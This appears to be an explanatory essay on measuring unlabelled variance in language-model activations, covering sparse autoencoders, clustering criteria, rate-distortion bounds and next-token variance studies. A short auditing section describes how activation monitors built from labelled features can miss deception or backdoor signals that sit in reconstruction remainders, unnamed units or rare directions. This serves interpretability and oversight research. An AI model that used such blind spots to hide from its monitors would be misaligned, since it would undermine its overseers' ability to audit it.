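# Unlabelled variance in language-model activations, and what clustering can say about it

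## What it means for variance to be labelled

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes the text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The list has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 512 in Pythia-70M, a small open model common in experiments. The model learns to compute these numbers during training, and no engineer assigned them meanings.

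Interpretability researchers collect activations for large numbers of tokens, look at which ones lie close together or along which directions they spread, and label the patterns with descriptions such as "French text", "plural noun" or "end of a sentence". Unlabelled variance is the part of the spread that these labels don't cover, so a different set of labels would leave a different part unlabelled. A measurement can show that a particular set of labels misses some of the variance, but this doesn't establish the much stronger claim about the model that nobody could interpret that variance.

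### Many concepts in one vector

Much of the work on this question looks at the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the residual stream is a running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. One can picture the stream as a channel between layers or as a draft of the output that grows with depth. The Alignment Forum post *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability* treats the two pictures as compatible.

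An activation vector has to hold many things at once, such as the current word, its grammatical role, the language, the topic, and what may come next. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of how it can. Each feature, roughly a property of the input that the network represents, has its own direction in activation space. The activation is a sum of these directions, each weighted by the strength of its feature on the current token. Superposition occurs when there are more features than dimensions in the vector. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, a reading along one also picks up traces of the others, which is called interference. If each feature is absent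 from most tokens, interference is rare and does little harm overall.

Their simplest demonstration squeezed five features into two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the trained network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare enough, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a smaller example, three colours in two dimensions, and adds that some features with a clear meaning have a more intricate geometry than a single direction.

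How much information can be recovered from a vector depends on the decoder as well as the vector. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the case of two rare features stored in a single number. A simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, but every linear decoder, given the same number, leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

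Single entries of the activation vector are poor candidates for labels. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a label for its variation would have to list all of these.

### Total variance and how a grouping splits it

The total variance of a large set of activations is their average squared distance from their mean. A category scheme lets us guess each activation more accurately by using the average of its category instead of the overall mean. The scheme's variance share is the resulting reduction in average squared error, as a fraction of the total variance. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, uses this definition.

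A share has no units, so it does not depend on the overall size of the vectors. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the work used a metric that did depend on it, and that this produced a spurious trend across model sizes of two orders of magnitude.

If the categories form a partition, so that each activation belongs to exactly one, the total variance splits exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the spread of the group means around the grand mean, with larger groups counting for more. The within-group part is the spread of the members around their own group mean. Four numbers are enough to see it. The values 1, 3, 5 and 7 have mean 4 and variance 5, and there are three ways to sort them into pairs:

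| Grouping | Group means | Between-group variance | Within-group variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) and (5, 7) | 2 and 6 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| (1, 5) and (3, 7) | 3 and 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| (1, 7) and (3, 5) | 4 and 4 | 0 | 5 | 0% |

Every row uses the same data with different labels, and the share ranges from 80% to zero. The bottom row sorts the numbers into "far from 4" and "near 4", a sensible grouping that anyone can understand and apply without error. It scores zero because a variance share measures only differences between group averages, and these two groups have the same average. A low share therefore depends on both the data and the labels, and does not show that the data lack order or that the labels are meaningless.

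The same split can be repeated within each group. Abrahao sorts activations by the next token in the text, then sorts those tokens into categories. This divides the total variance into three parts: differences between categories, differences between tokens in the same category, and differences between occurrences of the same token, which come from context.

### Three methods that start without labels

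Researchers can fix the categories in advance, as with parts of speech, or let an algorithm propose them. The algorithms most relevant here use only the activation values, so a person or another model has to describe the categories in words afterwards.

The algorithm k-means produces a partition. The researcher picks the number of clusters, k, by a rule of thumb or a statistical criterion, and the algorithm places k centres among the activations. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The final centres are called centroids. For the four numbers above and k = 2, the best solution is (1, 3) and (5, 7). Replacing each activation with its centroid leaves an error equal to the within-group variance, so for k-means the variance share equals the between-group share. The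 weakness of a partition is that it puts each token in only one cluster. A token can be a noun, in French, and in a legal document, and a partition can record that combination only by devoting a cluster to it. Recording every combination of ten independent yes-or-no properties would take 1,024 clusters.

The first principal component is the line through the mean along which the activations vary most. Principal component analysis then adds the line of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones, and repeats this until there are as many components as entries in the vector. Each activation is the mean plus some amount of each component. The components' shares of the variance always add up to 100%, so only the share covered by the first few is informative. For a given number of directions, no other choice leaves less squared error than the leading components. But the components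 must be at right angles to each other, and a vector of 512 entries has only 512 of them. If thousands of features share the space and are not at right angles to each other, each component will usually be a blend of features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to undo the blending. It converts each activation x into a list of unit strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. In Bricken and colleagues' version, the reconstruction is b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a fixed offset, each d is a unit's learned direction and each f is that unit's non-negative strength on the token. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Other versions replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active units, such as the 64 per token in Delisle and Tan's *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*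 (2026). The list of units, often called the dictionary, can be far longer than the activation vector. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units on eight billion activations. An autoencoder limited to one active unit per token is close to k-means.

### Two fractions under one name

Papers on sparse autoencoders usually report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is one minus the variance share. Two formulas go by that name. One divides the total squared error over all tokens by the total squared distance from the mean. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives this formula and notes that it equals 0 for a perfect reconstruction, 1 for one no better than the mean, and more than 1 for one that is worse. The other formula computes this ratio for each token and then averages the ratios.

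Suppose two tokens are each rebuilt with a squared error of 1. One is far from the mean, at a squared distance of 100, and the other is close to it, at 2. The ratio of sums is 2/102, about 2%, while the mean of the ratios is the average of 1% and 50%, or 25.5%. The ratio of sums is much lower because the distant token supplies nearly all of its denominator. The mean of ratios counts both tokens equally, and a token almost exactly on the mean could dominate it because that token's ratio would be very large. Only the ratio of sums divides by the total variance, so only it matches the split into between-group and within-group parts.

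The difference has caused confusion. Stefan Heimersheim, a research scientist at Apollo Research, reported that SAELens and SAEBench, two software packages for evaluating sparse autoencoders, used the mean of ratios. When he corrected his own calculation, his k-means figures fell by three to eight percentage points. He also found that the two measures were roughly proportional within a layer, but by a factor that varied between layers. Either formula is therefore probably safe for ranking methods at one layer, but comparing figures from different papers is unsafe unless both state the formula.

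Even papers that use the ratio of sums compute it in slightly different ways. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the variance of the errors in the numerator instead of their mean square, so a method that missed every activation by the same constant vector would get a perfect score. The denominator can also mislead. In some models, a few enormous values put nearly all the total variance along one direction, and Delisle and Tan describe autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the total while missing a third of the variance outside that direction.

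### What "unlabelled" can refer to

"Unexplained" or "unlabelled" variance can mean the remainder, which is the difference between an activation and a method's reconstruction of it. For sparse autoencoders, the remainder is nicknamed "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates the portion that a linear function of the activation can predict from the portion it cannot. Shi and colleagues point out that being able to predict a portion does not mean being able to name what it represents. The remainder can also contain familiar content. The training penalty shrinks unit strengths, so an autoencoder with a correct unit for French text may reconstruct only nine tenths of its strength, leaving a tenth in the remainder even though it represents only French.

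Variance can also be unlabelled in a second sense, when a unit or cluster helps reconstruct the activations but nobody can say what it represents. This variance counts as explained in any reconstruction score. Whether the unit or cluster gets a name depends on who looks, how long they look, and what they know. Elhage and colleagues reasonably declined to define features as properties that humans understand, because AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist would recognise at first. A unit without a name may be an artefact of the method or a concept that people lack.

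Activations also vary within a labelled category. Every noun in a text may carry the label "noun", but the activations of nouns still differ by word, sentence and subject. *Everyone Was Right* attributes parts of a token's variation to the word and its grammatical class, but these parts do not add up to the whole, because most of the variation comes from context. Abrahao argues that this variation is stored information about context, whereas earlier work tended to treat it as noise. A second set of labels, for topic or tone, might account for much of this variation.

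These amounts overlap in ways that depend on the method. Suppose someone names the lower cluster in the grouping (1, 3) and (5, 7) "small" but cannot name the other. The remainder is 20% of the variance, which for a partition is the same as the variation inside the clusters. But a reader who uses the centroid for the named cluster and the grand mean for the unnamed one accounts for only 40% of the variance, leaving 60% unlabelled. A paper could report either 20% or 60% as "unexplained". With a sparse autoencoder, the remainder differs from the variation inside a category, since other units may reconstruct the differences among nouns quite well.

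### Auditing a model through its activations

Keeping track of which variance is labelled matters to anyone who wants to check a model's internal states as well as its output. Bricken and colleagues argue that the space of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of the model, and they see no way to search it without breaking it into pieces that people can understand separately. One use they list for such pieces, or features, is monitoring a model by raising an alarm when a particular feature becomes active. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* includes a case study of this kind on prompt injection, in which text planted in a document is meant to override the model's instructions.

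An auditor with a dictionary of labelled units can search the labels for words like "deception" or "backdoor". If the relevant variation is in the remainder, the auditor has no unit to watch, though a probe (a classifier trained on activations to detect a property chosen in advance) might still find it. If the variation is in an unnamed unit, the auditor can log every time the unit is active and still not know whether to worry. A unit labelled "source code" may respond equally to a harmless program and to one with a hidden flaw, in which case the auditor needs a distinction within that category that the unit doesn't make.

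A method can explain a high share of the variance and still miss rare directions. Suppose a direction is active on one token in a million, and when active it moves the activation about as far from the mean as a typical token lies. This direction contributes roughly a millionth of the total variance, so a method could miss it entirely and still explain 99.9999%.

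## What the mathematics of clustering can and cannot show

The k-means algorithm divides any data into k clusters that account for some share of the variance, even when the data have no real clusters. To judge that share, we need to know how it grows with k and how large it would be for data without clusters. We can work out much of this mathematically before looking at any activations.

### Why fit alone cannot choose k

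The algorithm tries to place k centres c₁, …, c_k so as to minimise the sum of squared errors:

SSE_k = Σₓ minⱼ ‖x − cⱼ‖²

SSE_k is the sum of the squared distances from each activation to the nearest of k centres. With a single centre, the best position is the mean, so SSE₁ is the total squared distance from the mean. The variance share of k clusters is 1 − SSE_k/SSE₁.

The best attainable share of variance explained never falls as k rises. Schubert (2022) explains why in a footnote to *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*. If one more centre is added to the best solution for k, exactly on a point that has some error, that point's error drops to zero, and no other point does worse because each can keep its old centre. For the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7, the best shares for one to four clusters are 0%, 80%, 90% and 100%. Choosing k by fit alone would therefore give every point its own cluster.

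Actual runs are less orderly because finding the best centres is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The standard algorithm often stops at a solution that is hard to improve by small steps but is not the best one. If a published curve dips between k = 50 and k = 60, the run with 60 centres stopped at such a solution.

A high share of explained variance can also come from having too few points per cluster. If a researcher sorts 10,000 points at random into 1,000 groups, the group means will account for about 10% of the variance in that sample, because each mean reflects chance variation in its ten or so members. The same means explain none of the variance in new points. A share for a large k is therefore much more informative when the researcher computes it on activations that were not used to place the centres.

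### The elbow, the silhouette and the variance ratio

The elbow method is to plot SSE_k against k and look for the point where the steep curve flattens. The idea is that separating real clusters removes a lot of error, while splitting a real cluster removes little.

Data without clusters produce much the same curve. Suppose the points lie evenly along a line. The best k centres divide the line into k equal pieces, and the error falls to 1/k² of its starting value. As k goes from 1 to 5, the error is 100%, 25%, 11%, 6% and 4% of that value, and the plot seems to have an elbow at two or three. Schubert shows similar plots for three well-separated clusters, for uniform data and for a single normal cloud. The apparent bend also moves when someone rescales an axis or extends the range of k, and most of the many published formulas for locating it have the same problem.

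The silhouette uses distances between points. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

which runs from −1 to 1, and the rule is to choose the k with the highest average score. With k = 1 there is no other cluster, so b doesn't exist and the rule can never return the answer "no clusters". High dimension causes a further difficulty. In a round Gaussian cloud with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart, so a and b are almost equal, every score is close to zero, and the winning k may depend on tiny differences.

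An older score, the variance ratio criterion of Caliński and Harabasz, corrects the fit for the number of clusters. With n points it is

[(SSE₁ − SSE_k)/(k − 1)] / [SSE_k/(n − k)]

and higher is better. It looks like the F-statistic that statisticians use to test whether several groups have different means. Schubert warns against using it for such a test, because k-means has already placed the means so as to make the groups differ.

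### The gap statistic and the Bayesian information criterion

A more principled approach is to ask how much the error would fall on data with no clusters. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, built the gap statistic on this comparison. The researcher clusters the real data at each k, then generates reference data sets without clusters, usually uniform over the range of the real data, and clusters those too. The gap is

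Gap_k = average of log SSE_k on the reference data − log SSE_k on the real data

and the rule picks the smallest k for which Gap_k ≥ Gap_(k+1) − s_(k+1), where s measures the spread of the simulated values. In an example in GraphPad's manual for its Prism software, the gap at k = 3 exceeds the gap at k = 4 minus its standard deviation, so the answer is three.

A poor choice of reference data can make the method find clusters that don't exist. Suppose the real points lie evenly along the diagonal of a square, and the reference points fill the square. With k clusters, the error falls as 1/k² on the line but only about as 1/k in the square, so the gap keeps growing with k and the rule selects too many clusters. Spreading the reference points along the principal components of the real data fixes the problem in this case.

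The logarithm is also a choice. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid, 2011) shows that any k satisfying the original inequality also satisfies the version without the logarithm, but the reverse does not hold. Since the rule takes the smallest k that passes, dropping the logarithm can lower the chosen k but never raise it.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets fit against the number of fitted parameters:

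BIC_k = −2 ln L_k + p_k ln n

L_k is the likelihood of the data under a model with k clusters, p_k is the number of parameters in that model, and lower values of the criterion are better. For k-means, the clusters are round Gaussians of equal width. Each cluster adds d coordinates and a weight, which makes k(d + 1) parameters once we include the shared width. Apart from terms that hardly vary with k, −2 ln L_k equals nd ln SSE_k plus a term for recording which cluster each point belongs to, which is 2n ln k when the clusters are of equal size.

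The criterion depends heavily on the assumption that clusters are round. For example, a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions might have 3% of its variance in one direction, instead of the 1% it would have if it were round. Cutting the cloud in half across that direction lowers the squared error by about 1.9%, which lowers nd ln SSE_k by about 1.93n. Recording which half each point is in adds 2n ln 2, or about 1.39n, and for large n the penalty on the extra parameters is negligible by comparison. The BIC is therefore better for two clusters than for one, even though the data form a single, slightly elongated cloud, and the gap widens with more data.

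Schubert tried many rules on two-dimensional toy data, each with a lower and a higher limit on k. Where the table gives two numbers, the answer changed with the limit.

| Rule | Three separate clusters | 25 clusters, some touching | Uniform data | One normal cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneedle, an elbow formula | 3 | 8 or 10 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 6 |
| Silhouette | 3 | 21 | 4 | 3 |
| Variance ratio | 3 | 25 | 9 or 20 | 4 |
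| BIC, as first published for k-means | 3 | 25 or 100 | 9 or 25 | 1 |
| BIC, corrected | 3 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap statistic | 3 | unstable | more than 1, unstable | 1 |

Every method works when the clusters are few and far apart, but a plot would also show the clusters in that case. Schubert notes that the variance ratio's poor answers on the uniform and normal data can still be recognised from its scores. The gap statistic's failure on uniform data is more surprising, because its reference data are also uniform. Schubert recommends the variance ratio, the BIC or the gap statistic over the elbow, but doubts that any of them can fix an analysis whose data do not suit k-means. The corrected BIC performs best in the table, but its model requires round clusters like those in the toy data, and there is no reason to expect clusters of activations to be round.

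### Stability under resampling

Another way to choose k is to repeat the clustering on slightly different data and keep the values of k that give consistent results. Levine and Domany, in *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity*, made an early proposal of this kind, and von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, reviews the theory. In a typical version, the researcher draws many random subsamples, clusters each one into k groups, and compares every pair of partitions on the points they share. The instability is the average disagreement:

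Instab(k) = average over pairs of dist(C_b, C_b′)

where C_b is the partition of subsample b. One common distance is the fraction of points on which two partitions still disagree after the best possible renaming of clusters. Because disagreement tends to grow with k even on data without clusters, many researchers divide it by the instability of unstructured or shuffled data before picking the smallest value.

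A stable partition need not correspond to real clusters. Von Luxburg describes a theorem about an ideal algorithm that always finds the best centres. Its instability shrinks to zero as the sample grows, for every number of clusters k that has only one best set of centres. If two of three clusters are close together, the ideal algorithm with k = 2 merges those two every time. Two-means also cuts an elongated Gaussian cloud across its long axis in every large sample, so the partition is perfectly stable even though the cloud contains no clusters.

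Von Luxburg thinks this result depends largely on the idealisation. Real k-means starts from random centres and can stop at different solutions, which can help reveal a wrong k. With two well-separated groups on a line, three centres and a suitable starting scheme, about half the runs split one group and half split the other, and this instability correctly counts against k = 3. When k is too small, stability depends on subtle features of the data. The general pattern is still a conjecture, proved only in simple settings, and von Luxburg expects it to hold for around ten clusters but not for around a hundred. She calls the question of whether a data set has 100 or 105 clusters "pretty useless". Partitions of activations into thousands of clusters are far beyond the range of this theory, although instability at that scale would still be a reason to doubt them.

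### Two clusters in a cloud that has none

The simplest unstructured data set is a single Gaussian, or bell curve. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the best split into two clusters is at the mean. The upper half then averages σ√(2/π), about 0.80σ, and the lower half averages the same amount below zero. The variance between the halves is the square of that number, (2/π)σ², so the split explains about 64% of the total variance. A single bell curve can therefore produce two clusters that explain 64% of the variance along one direction, and a researcher might well mistake them for two kinds of token.

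For any number of dimensions, let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the variances along the principal components. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, give the share that the best two clusters explain:

(2/π) · λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

The best split cuts across the direction of greatest variance. The two halves have the same mean along all perpendicular directions, so the split explains none of the variance there. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) derives the same formula. If the Gaussian is isotropic (has equal variance in every direction), the split explains 64%/d of the total variance in d dimensions, or 0.64% in 100 dimensions.

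Huang and colleagues use the formula to improve SigClust, which tests whether splitting data into two clusters explains more of the variance than it would for data from a single Gaussian. The test estimates the variances λ from the data, simulates Gaussian data with those variances, and compares the two-means results for the real and simulated data. It defines a cluster as a sample from one Gaussian, so uniform data may not count as a single cluster, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A significant result can therefore reflect a non-Gaussian shape without any gap between groups.

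When there are few points and many dimensions, the largest variance estimated from the sample tends to exceed the true one. This makes the simulated two-means share too high, so the test may miss real clusters.

### A ceiling for any number of clusters

For more than two clusters, rate-distortion theory gives a useful bound. Claude Shannon founded this theory of lossy compression to find the fewest bits that can describe a signal to within a given error.

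A partition is also a compression scheme. To describe an activation, one sends the number of its cluster, which carries at most log₂ k bits, and the receiver replaces the activation with the centroid. For a single Gaussian variable with variance σ², getting the mean squared error down to D requires at least ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits. An isotropic Gaussian in d dimensions consists of d such variables, all independent, so an average error of D per dimension requires at least d times as many. The cluster number has to supply them:

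(d/2) · log₂(σ²/D) ≤ log₂ k

Rearranging gives D/σ² ≥ k^(−2/d). The left side is the fraction of variance that the clusters fail to explain, so

variance share ≤ 1 − k^(−2/d)

No partition of an isotropic Gaussian into k clusters can beat this, whatever algorithm produced it.

| Dimensions | Ceiling, 2 clusters | Ceiling, 10 clusters | Ceiling, 1,000 clusters | Fewest clusters that could explain half |
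|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 99.9% | 2 |
| 10 | 13% | 37% | 75% | 32 |
| 100 | 1.4% | 4.5% | 13% | 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵ |
| 512 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 2²⁵⁶, about 10⁷⁷ |

In 100 dimensions, ten clusters explain at most 4.5% of the variance and a thousand at most about 13%. Explaining half would take at least 2⁵⁰ clusters, about 140,000 times the eight billion activations on which Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders. Small numbers of clusters fall short of the upper bound. Two clusters explain 0.64%, compared with a bound of 1.4%, and ten clusters with equidistant centres explain about 2.6%, compared with 4.5%.

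When variance is spread over many directions, we should expect a handful of categories to leave most of it unlabelled. On an isotropic cloud in 100 dimensions, hardly any way of sorting the points into ten categories would explain more than 4% of the variance, and none would explain 10%. So if ten categories explain only 4% of the variance in a set of activations, that does not by itself show that they have missed nearly everything of interest.

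The ceiling applies to isotropic Gaussian data, not to all high-dimensional data. If the data formed ten tight, distant clusters in 100 dimensions, ten centroids would explain close to 100% of the variance. A share well above the ceiling on fresh data is therefore evidence that the data are not an isotropic Gaussian, though unequal variances are a more likely explanation than clusters.

Unequal variances can change these figures greatly. Suppose ten of the 100 directions share 90% of the variance equally, and the other 90 share the remaining 10% equally. The best code uses all its bits on the ten large directions until the error in each falls to the variance of a small direction. In this range, the ceiling on variance explained is 90% of the ceiling for ten dimensions, which gives 33% for ten clusters and 67% for a thousand. Explaining half the variance could take as few as 58 clusters, compared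 with 2⁵⁰ when the variances are equal, even though the data are still a single Gaussian with no separate groups.

When nearly all the variance lies along one direction, the most lopsided case, two clusters explain about 64% of it. Delisle and Tan found variance this concentrated in some models. To judge the share that clusters explain, we therefore need the variances along the principal components as well as the length of the vector.

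### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

None of the rules above chooses k reliably on every kind of data, and one might hope that somebody will eventually find a rule that does. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can have three properties that each sound reasonable. His result concerns a clustering function, which takes the distances between a fixed set of at least two points and returns a partition, choosing the number of clusters itself. The properties are these:

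- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged. Switching from metres to feet should not create clusters.
- Richness: every possible partition of the points is the answer for some set of distances.
- Consistency: if the function returns a partition, and someone then shrinks distances within its clusters and stretches distances between them, or leaves some as they are, the function returns the same partition.

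Richness, scale invariance and consistency cannot all hold. By richness, the function puts every point in its own cluster for some set of distances d₁, and puts all the points in one cluster for some set d₂. If we multiply d₂ by a number large enough that every distance in it exceeds every distance in d₁, then by scale invariance the function must still return one cluster. But every distance in d₁ is between clusters, and the scaled distances are all larger, so by consistency the function must also keep every point in its own cluster, which is a contradiction.

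Any two of the properties can hold together. Single linkage, which joins the closest points first and then points farther apart, satisfies a different pair depending on when it stops. It violates richness if it stops at a fixed number of clusters, scale invariance if it stops at a fixed distance, and consistency if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance.

Most critics have objected to consistency. Shrinking the distances inside a cluster can pull its points into two tight groups with a gap between them. A sensible method might then report two clusters, but consistency requires it to keep its original answer. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) attributes the contradiction to new clusters forming in this way.

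Several ways of relaxing the axioms remove the contradiction. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* describes a weaker form of consistency, refinement-consistency, which is compatible with scale invariance and richness as long as richness no longer covers the partition that puts each point in its own cluster. The same paper reports proposals to apply axioms to measures of clustering quality instead of clustering functions, or to use the axioms to classify methods without requiring every method to satisfy all of them. For algorithms such as k-means, where the researcher supplies k, *Towards Continuous Consistency Axiom* (2022) describes Kleinberg's weaker condition, k-richness, which requires only that every partition into exactly k clusters be possible.

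Changing the type of output helps more than changing the type of input. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) proves a version of the impossibility for points joined in a network, and proposes a new consistency axiom to avoid it. According to *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026), methods that return a hierarchy, with small clusters nested inside larger ones, can satisfy the counterparts of all three axioms at once. These methods don't require a single level of detail, but anyone who wants a single list of categories still has to choose where to cut the hierarchy.

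Under the theorem, any automatic rule that chooses k from distances alone must give up at least one of the three properties, so an algorithm's choice of k is not necessarily right. The theorem does not address whether a particular partition matches something real, so it does not prove that clustering is arbitrary, although it is sometimes read that way.

### Clusters for a purpose

If the data and the mathematics leave several partitions open, the choice among them has to depend on their purpose. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, distinguishes realist aims, where the researcher hopes to discover a structure that already exists, from constructive aims, where the researcher wants a convenient division whether or not it matches any real boundary. Biologists delimiting species have a realist aim, and a company grouping its customers for advertising may have a constructive one.

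Even when the aim is to find real groups, more than one partition can qualify. Hennig points out that the division of people by sex is real, yet men's and women's answers to an attitude survey may not differ significantly, let alone form separate clusters. Members of one species may vary widely in size and location, which makes k-means a poor choice because it heavily penalises large distances within a cluster. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) adds that k-means ignores whether there are gaps between clusters. A researcher therefore has to say in advance what kind of group would count, and why the method should find such groups.

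von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, make a similar argument about comparing algorithms. They contend that nobody can judge a clustering algorithm without knowing why the user wants clusters and what the user will do with them, so clustering should not be treated as a mathematical problem independent of its application. Schubert's data with 25 clusters show how this works in practice. Eight clusters gave the largest structural improvement, 21 kept the touching groups together, and 25 matched the way he had generated the data. Each could be the right answer for somebody.

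This view could be used to justify any result, since a researcher can always invent a purpose to fit the clusters that came out. Hennig's answer is that researchers should state their aim and requirements openly, so that others can check the clusters against them. He also thinks some divisions are better than others, because experience of the world makes some distinctions very hard to avoid.

The share of variance that clusters explain is the right score for an engineer who wants to store activations in less space and cares about squared error. The available storage then determines k. The share is weak evidence for a researcher with the realist aim of finding distinctions that the model itself uses, because k-means can cut a smooth cloud of activations in half and explain much of its variance. To show that the model uses a distinction, the researcher needs evidence from outside the clustering,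 such as a change in the model's output when someone alters the activation along the line between two centroids.

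## Measurements against named categories

Researchers don't need to justify a set of clusters if they fix the labels first and then measure how much of the variance those labels account for. Two studies from July 2026 did this with very different labels. Abrahao grouped activations by the next token in the text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models and used directions in activation space that each correspond to a word the model might output. In both studies, the labels accounted for only a small part of the variance.

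### Sorting activations by the next token

Abrahao ran text from WikiText-103, a collection of English Wikipedia articles, through 14 open models in sequences of 512 tokens. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. He took the activation from the second-to-last layer at every position and grouped the activations by the token that came next. For each token that came next at least 50 times, he recorded the mean and variance of its activations. In a small portion of the corpus, 500 to 560 tokens per model met this threshold, and in a larger portion, 24,000 to 26,000 did.

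He then grouped the tokens into ten categories by running k-means on their mean activations. The finest labels therefore come from the text, but the broad categories come from clustering and only partly match parts of speech. As a check, he also grouped the tokens by part of speech, without clustering.

Written out, Abrahao's three-part split of the total squared spread is

Σ_c n_c σ_c² + Σ_c n_c ‖μ_c − m_k(c)‖² + Σ_k N_k ‖m_k − μ_G‖²

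Here n_c is the number of activations assigned to token c, μ_c is their mean, and σ_c² is their average squared distance from that mean. m_k(c) is the mean of the category that contains c, N_k is the number of activations in category k, and μ_G is the mean of all activations. The three sums are, in order, the variation due to context, to differences between tokens within a category, and to differences between categories. Dividing each sum by the total gives its share of the variance.

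| Model | Context, same next token | Tokens within a category | Ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In the models other than GPT-2 XL, the ten categories account for 4–12% of the variance, differences among tokens within a category for 4–13%, and context for 79–91%. In GPT-2 XL, the category means lie almost on a single line, and the ten categories account for 28%. Abrahao treats this model as a degenerate case and does not identify the cause.

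The last two columns together give the share of variance explained by the exact next token, which is between 9% and 21% in the models other than GPT-2 XL. In these models, a scheme that assigns each next token to one word class cannot explain more than about a fifth of the variance, because grouping tokens into classes can only lose information about which token came next.

The share is low because the model computes the activation before the next token appears. After "She ordered a cup of", the text might continue with "tea" or "coffee", and the activation is identical in both cases although the label differs. The activation also carries information about the text so far, including the current word. When the next token is "the", the current word might be "of", "in" or "because", and the split counts any resulting difference in the activation as context. The current word is easy to identify,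 so some of the 79–91% would be easy to label with a second scheme. Abrahao does not report how much.

The split is fairly stable. It hardly changes between about 500 tokens and about 25,000, and it doesn't change consistently with model size. Using parts of speech instead of the ten clusters gives a broadly similar result. Abrahao also kept the categories fixed and repeated the measurement in four models on a sample of the Pile, which is more varied than Wikipedia. Context accounted for 83–87% of the variance and the ten categories for 6–10%, within a few points of the Wikipedia figures. These checks make it unlikely that the low category share comes from one corpus or one choice of tokens. They don't show that the ten clusters are natural groups, and Gaussian data with the same covariance but no linguistic structure nearly reproduce the clusters' separation.

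The results come from a single-author preprint, and Abrahao withdrew an earlier version before review after finding errors in it. One was the spurious trend with model size. In another, he took an average cosine of about −0.10 between pairs of category means, measured from their common centre, as a sign that training had spread the ten means out symmetrically. Any ten vectors that have equal length when measured from their own mean have an average pairwise cosine of −1/9, or about −0.11, so the result was not evidence of an effect of training.

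The earlier version also included a detector for unfamiliar text, which scored 0.91–0.97, where 0.5 is chance. It turned out to be counting tokens that had no stored statistics, and its score fell to 0.36–0.45 on tokens that had them. Abrahao deserves credit for publishing these errors, but they are also a reason for someone else to repeat the measurements. So far the measurements cover English text and models of up to 6.9 billion parameters without instruction tuning, mostly at one layer.

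### Why activations for the same category differ

In image classifiers, activations for pictures of the same class converge toward a single point late in training, an effect called neural collapse. Language models never complete this collapse. To explain why, Abrahao proposes that the leftover spread is stored context rather than noise.

The spread must come from context in the sense that the model computes each activation from the preceding text, so two activations before the same token can differ only if the text before them differs. It is still worth testing whether the model needs that difference to perform its task.

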